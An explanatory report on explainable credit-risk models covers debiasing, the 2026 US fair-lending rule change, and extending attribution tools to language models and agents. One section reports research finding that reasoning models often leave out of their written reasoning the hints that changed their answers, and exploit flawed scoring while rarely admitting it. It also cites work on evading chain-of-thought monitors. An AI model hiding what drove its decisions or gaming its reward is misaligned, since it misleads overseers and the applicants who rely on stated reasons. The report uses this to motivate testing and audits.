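Their main proposal is a limited waiver. A bank could use a complex model that doesn't fully meet the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the shortfall is small. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some run by outsiders), closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. It would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. Without such a waiver, they argue, banks would lose tools that could help them manage risk and serve customers better.

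Circuit breakers suit some banking models better than others. A breaker can quickly stop a fraud model that suddenly blocks a third of all card payments, or a credit model that refuses twice as many people as usual. But the breaker won't trip if the credit model approves 2,000 people it should have refused while the total number of approvals stays normal.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tighter limits on models that set a bank's capital requirement. They cite Intesa Sanpaolo as one of the banks that already use machine learning in these models. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of loan, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement. If the standard method requires 100 million of capital and the bank's model requires 60 million, a floor of 80% would make the bank hold 80 million. The bank would keep some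 benefit from a better model, and a serious error would do less damage.

The opposing view is that supervisors should require glass-box models for important decisions. Rudin argues that a bank would give up little accuracy, and the few credit studies of EBMs partly support her. With a readable model, the bank also avoids disputes about whether an explanation is faithful, and its validators can correct a bad curve directly. *Managing explanations* itself quotes advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that insurers could restrict themselves to simple, explainable systems and use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

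Requiring lenders to use glass-box models has two weaknesses. Some black boxes may be better, as TabPFN-3 appeared to be on small sets of loans, and banning them would make lenders refuse some good borrowers and accept some bad ones for the sake of readability. Lenders could also easily meet the requirement with a model that is still hard to understand, such as an additive model with 4,000 terms or one whose strongest input is a supplier's secret score.

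The two positions are close in practice, because a bank can't show that its trees are unambiguously better without first building a good readable model to compare them with. For consumer credit, the sensible rule is probably to start with that readable model and require developers to show, on newer loans, that the black box avoids enough defaults to justify the extra risk. Many black boxes would fail that test, so a supervisor wouldn't need to ban them.

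### Discrimination without a protected column

A model may predict well and still treat some groups worse than others. Many lenders try to prevent this by leaving out protected attributes, such as race or sex, which the law forbids them to discriminate on. This is rarely enough, because other columns in the data can act as proxies for the protected attributes.

Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from a model's inputs but keeps postcode, and in ten postcodes 80% of the residents belong to one ethnic group. If people there defaulted more often in the past, perhaps because earlier lenders had charged them higher rates, the model gives those postcodes a higher risk. Most members of the group who live there then get a worse score, even though ethnicity is not an input. A proxy can also be a combination of columns. Postcode, employer and type of phone may each reveal little about ethnicity but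 reveal a lot together.

Alcarva measured the effect on his 20,000 applications from Southern Europe, after excluding sensitive attributes from the data. Logistic regression had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning that the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 0.67 times everyone else's. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of this group. Among people who would have repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower than everyone else's.

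The neural network predicted defaults better, but its ratio was only 0.58, or 35 approvals in the group for every 60 elsewhere. These figures show that a readable model can still be unfair, but they don't show why the neural network's gap was wider. One possible reason is that more flexible models can combine columns into better proxies.

Alcarva then tried to reduce the gap. One of his methods, reweighing, gives each training record the weight

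w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose the group makes up 20% of borrowers, and 15% of all borrowers default but 25% of the group do. Defaulters from the group are then 5% of the records, so each gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.15/0.05, or 0.6, and each member who repaid gets 1.13. In the weighted data, the group defaults at the same 15% rate as everyone else. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, above the 0.734 of plain logistic regression.

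These results are encouraging, but they come from one lender. If a group's higher default rate is real and likely to continue, reweighing can make the model underestimate its risk, so some of the extra borrowers may get loans they can't repay. The bank should compare predicted and actual defaults within each group before and after reweighing.

An EBM can show where a gap comes from. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the lender's borrowers. Leaving out the pair term, the average contributions to log-odds might be:

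| Feature | The group | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | +0.24 | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| Income | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | +0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **+0.52** | **−0.13** | **0.65** |

Because the model is a sum, the differences add up exactly to the gap between the groups' average scores. Card use accounts for almost half of that gap, so the validator should check whether card use predicts default equally well in both groups. If members of the group who use 90% of their limit default less often than the model predicts, the curve is unfair to them and bad for business. For boosted trees, averaging interventional SHAP values by group gives a similar breakdown.

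A validator can't tell from the table whether the gap is acceptable. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, separates disparity, bias and discrimination for this reason. A difference in outcomes is a disparity, but calling it discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. The validator also needs to know who belongs to which group, but US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the measured gap less certain.

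### The 2026 change to US lending law

Until recently, a US lender could break federal lending law through a model's effects alone. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, also called disparate impact, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. This gave validators a legal reason to search among equally accurate models for one with a smaller gap between groups.

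The CFPB removed the disparate-impact test with effect from 21 July 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the text of ECOA contains no language about effects, and that the Federal Reserve relied only on congressional reports when it introduced the test in 1977. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them under ECOA.

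Intentional discrimination remains illegal, as does using a proxy designed or applied to favour or disadvantage a protected group, such as postcodes added to keep a particular group out. However, a lender whose model has a ratio of 0.67 because of ordinary credit data faces much less legal risk under the federal rule than before. The new rule could discourage some lenders from testing for proxies, because continuing to use a proxy after a test has identified it would be harder to defend as innocent. Skipping these tests would be short-sighted, because they also find groups for whom the model is inaccurate.

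The rule may not last. Two housing and community organisations and two companies sued in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. They argue that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics does cover effects. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software that detects bias in credit models, so it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, on behalf of the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

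If a court strikes the rule down, lenders that followed it in good faith may still have a defence under ECOA. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points to a section of the act that protects them in that case, but they shouldn't count on it under other laws. Cooley warns that state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgages, may still impose liability for disparate impact. State laws differ, so a lender that operates nationally can't drop its tests just because one federal regulation has changed. For each model, it should record the gaps it found, the alternatives it tried and how much accuracy each would have lost.

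## Do the tools work on language models and AI agents?

Most of the tools described so far need a table with named columns, but a language model reads text. A lender can still measure which parts of a document affect a language model's answer, but the results are harder to interpret than an EBM's terms. The lender can't safely rely on the model's own explanations of its answers instead. For credit decisions, a lender can avoid much of the problem by having the language model fill in a table and a glass-box model calculate the score from it.

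### A memo instead of a table

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. An income of 45,000 might become three tokens, "45", a comma and "000", none of which represents the income on its own.

An EBM can learn one curve for income in the lender's table because income is always in the same column. In a loan officer's memo, income might be in the second sentence or the tenth, or the officer might have written only that the applicant "earns a teacher's salary". The twentieth token might be part of the income in one memo and "the" in another, so a curve for the twentieth token would be useless. The token also has no sensible average value for SHAP to substitute when treating it as unknown.

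SHAP and LIME can still explain the answer to one memo, by removing some of its words and querying the model again. Suppose the invented applicant's missed payment was the bank's own error, and an officer has corrected the memo to "Income 45,000. Card use 90%. No missed payments." The lender asks a language model to answer "refuse" or "approve" and records the log-odds of "refuse". (These are the odds of an answer, not of default.) Removing "no" and "missed" in turn might give:

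| Words left in the last sentence | Log-odds of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| "payments" | 0.0 |
| "no payments" | 0.0 |
| "missed payments" | +1.0 |
| "no missed payments" | −0.4 |

The word "missed" contributes +1.0 if SHAP adds it before "no" and −0.4 if SHAP adds it after, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.3. The value for "no" is −0.7. The two values correctly sum to −0.4, but a chart that colours each word by its value would mark "missed" as a reason to refuse, although the sentence helped the applicant. If the analyst treats "no missed" as one feature, it gets −0.4, which is much easier to understand. Someone has to choose such phrases for every memo, whereas a lender can group its columns once.

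The altered memos are also strange. Nobody writes "Card use 90%. Payments." in a loan file, so the lender may learn little from the model's answer about how it handles real memos. A better test replaces the sentence with one an officer could have written, such as "One missed payment four months ago". If the log-odds rise from −0.4 to +0.9, the lender knows that the payment record affects the model's answer in the expected direction.

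Attributions are most useful for finding text that should not matter, as when LIME exposed the classifier that relied on message headers. If the applicant's name or the branch's letterhead gets a large attribution, the lender has good reason to investigate. The lender should then change only that text and check whether the answer changes.

The exact values are less reliable. KernelSHAP made large errors on text in the *QuadraSHAP* tests, and Krishna and colleagues found that different methods seldom rank the same words similarly. Both tests used classifiers, which return one result per document and are easier to explain than models that write their answers.

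### Long answers and many steps

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it:

p(reply) = p(t₁ | memo) × p(t₂ | memo, t₁) × p(t₃ | memo, t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁ is the first token of the reply, t₂ the second, and so on. Attributing each token of a 200-token reply to each token of a 300-token memo would produce 60,000 numbers, not counting the effects of the reply's own earlier tokens, which can be large. If the reply begins "This applicant looks risky", the word "refuse" at the end may depend mainly on "risky", and the lender still has to find out why the model wrote "risky".

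Many systems also choose each token partly at random, so the same memo can lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. If the supplier shows the probability of each token, the lender can compare those probabilities across versions of the memo. Otherwise, it has to run each version many times and count the refusals. It would need more than 4,000 runs with a phrase, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the phrase raises the refusal rate from 50% to 53%.

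An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching records or sending messages, and decides what to do next based on the results. Suppose an agent handles the invented applicant's file. It requests a credit report, but the request fails, so it uses an old copy that still includes the payment the bank wrongly recorded as missed, and recommends refusal. An attribution for the recommendation would correctly point to the missed payment, but it wouldn't show that the request had failed two steps earlier, which the lender needs to know.

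For an agent, a complete log is often more useful than an attribution. The log should contain the model version, every instruction, every document the agent read, every action it took and every response it got. With this, an investigator can replace the old credit report with the correct one and rerun the remaining steps. The saved responses matter because the credit agency's records may have changed since the decision. The investigator should first disconnect the agent from live systems, or the rerun might send the applicant a second letter.

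A log records that the agent used an old report instead of asking for help, but not why. The obvious way to find out is to read the reasons the model wrote at the time.

### Why the model's own reasons aren't enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out things that affected the answer. Because it is easy to read and often sensible, a loan officer could mistake it for a record of how the model reached its decision.

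In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning showed that it had used the hint. On average, the reasoning showed this in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

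Researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of their explanations.

Both named models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The questions were also artificial, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing. This is a good reason to read an agent's reasoning when it plans a long task. It is less reassuring about a short loan memo, because a model can probably answer "refuse" without writing any steps.

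A bank can run the hint test on its own model. It could take 500 old memos and add the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to a copy of each. Suppose 60 recommendations change from approval to refusal, while five change when the bank reruns the original memos. The added line then accounts for about 55 of the changes. If 15 of the explanations mention the manager, about 40 leave out what changed the answer. The bank could do the same with names or postcodes, which would also test for discrimination.

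US law requires lenders to tell applicants which factors they actually considered. If a language model refuses someone because of the manager's remark but writes "high card use", a notice based on that text would be inaccurate. The lender would have trouble noticing the error, since 90% card use is a believable reason.

### Facts from the language model, a score from the glass box

A lender can instead limit the language model to extracting facts. The language model reads the documents and fills in named fields, and an EBM uses those fields to calculate the probability of default. For the invented applicant, the language model might return:

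| Field | Extracted value | Passage in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 45,000 | "Salary of 3,750 a month" |
| Card use | 90% | "Balance 4,500, limit 5,000" |
| Missed payment in past six months | Yes | "March payment missing. Bank error, since corrected" |

With these values, the EBM gives log-odds of −0.2, which is a default probability of 45%, and the lender refuses the loan. The EBM's chart shows exactly how it got that result. But the third value is wrong, because the language model overlooked the second half of the note. With the correct value, the probability is 19% and the lender approves the loan.

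The score is now as readable as any other EBM score, and the lender can take the reasons for a refusal from the EBM's terms. The language model is still a black box, but its output is much easier to check than a bare recommendation to refuse would be. A clerk who compares the third value with the passage beside it can see the mistake in seconds, without knowing why the language model made it.

The lender still has to measure how often the extraction fails. If the language model gets each field wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, 18% of applications with ten fields contain at least one error. If the lender checks 300 values by hand and finds no mistakes, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. It should check unusual documents separately, such as the accounts of self-employed people, because their error rate may be much higher. Showing a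 passage beside each value doesn't help if the language model missed the relevant document.

The choice of fields determines how much of the decision people can understand. "Months with current employer" is a fact on which two clerks would usually agree. A field like "reliability, from 1 to 10" leaves the judgement to the language model, which might base it on the applicant's spelling or name. The EBM would then show +0.9 for reliability, but nobody would know what that meant, as with a supplier's behaviour score.

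Judgement fields can also spoil a test on past loans. Suppose a lender uses a language model to rate the prospects of each applicant's employer, based on documents from 2022. If an employer collapsed in 2023 and the language model learned about it in training, the rating contains information that no one had when the lender made the loan. The model would look more accurate in the test than it would be in use. Restricting the language model to facts it can quote from the documents reduces this risk.

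This design loses some information, because a memo may contain something important that fits none of the fields. The lender can find out how much this reduces accuracy by comparing the EBM's predictions on newer loans with those of a language model that reads the whole file. If the language model predicts clearly better, people can read the cases where the two disagree and look for a missing field. This may take several attempts, but each new field adds a curve to the EBM that a validator can inspect.

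### What US supervisors ask

The April 2026 guidance on model risk would cover the EBM in this design, but probably not the language model. The OCC said the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it was right to remove rules that didn't fit language models, but risky to leave nothing in their place, since examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems.

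In April, the agencies also planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's bulletin. They had apparently not published it by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns the agency's examinations of banks' technology.

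However, the three federal agencies were already asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from October published in Khaleej Times.

The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November, with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Under an executive order, the federal government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers, but says it applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles still govern other models. A lender with the two-part design would therefore have to consider both documents.

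The framework includes a sample method for sorting uses of AI into four risk tiers based on seven factors, one of which is explainability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) summarises that factor as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as adverse action notices. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, "high".

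A bank would be mistaken to treat the reasons that a language model writes as the rationale, because they often leave out what changed the answer. The EBM's terms, together with the passages behind each extracted value, would be far better evidence.

For agents, the framework puts more weight on records and limits. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The OCC also suggests that banks set testable limits on what an agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that an action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This is sensible because a bank can check whether an agent opened a forbidden file without working out why it did.

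The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). For the two-part design, the lender could keep a fixed set of documents with known answers and rerun the extraction on them after every change. If a new version starts to record corrected bank errors as missed payments, the EBM's scores will be wrong even though the EBM itself hasn't changed.

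None of this creates new requirements. The framework is for examiners, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. But existing law still applies, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports the OCC's warning that these systems' opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

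Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework is too weak because it doesn't deal with the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

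The first demand overlaps with Regulation B, which already entitles refused applicants to specific and accurate reasons, whatever model the lender uses. Independent audits would add more, because applicants have no way to discover that a believable reason is false. An auditor with access to the system could change the facts in an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes.
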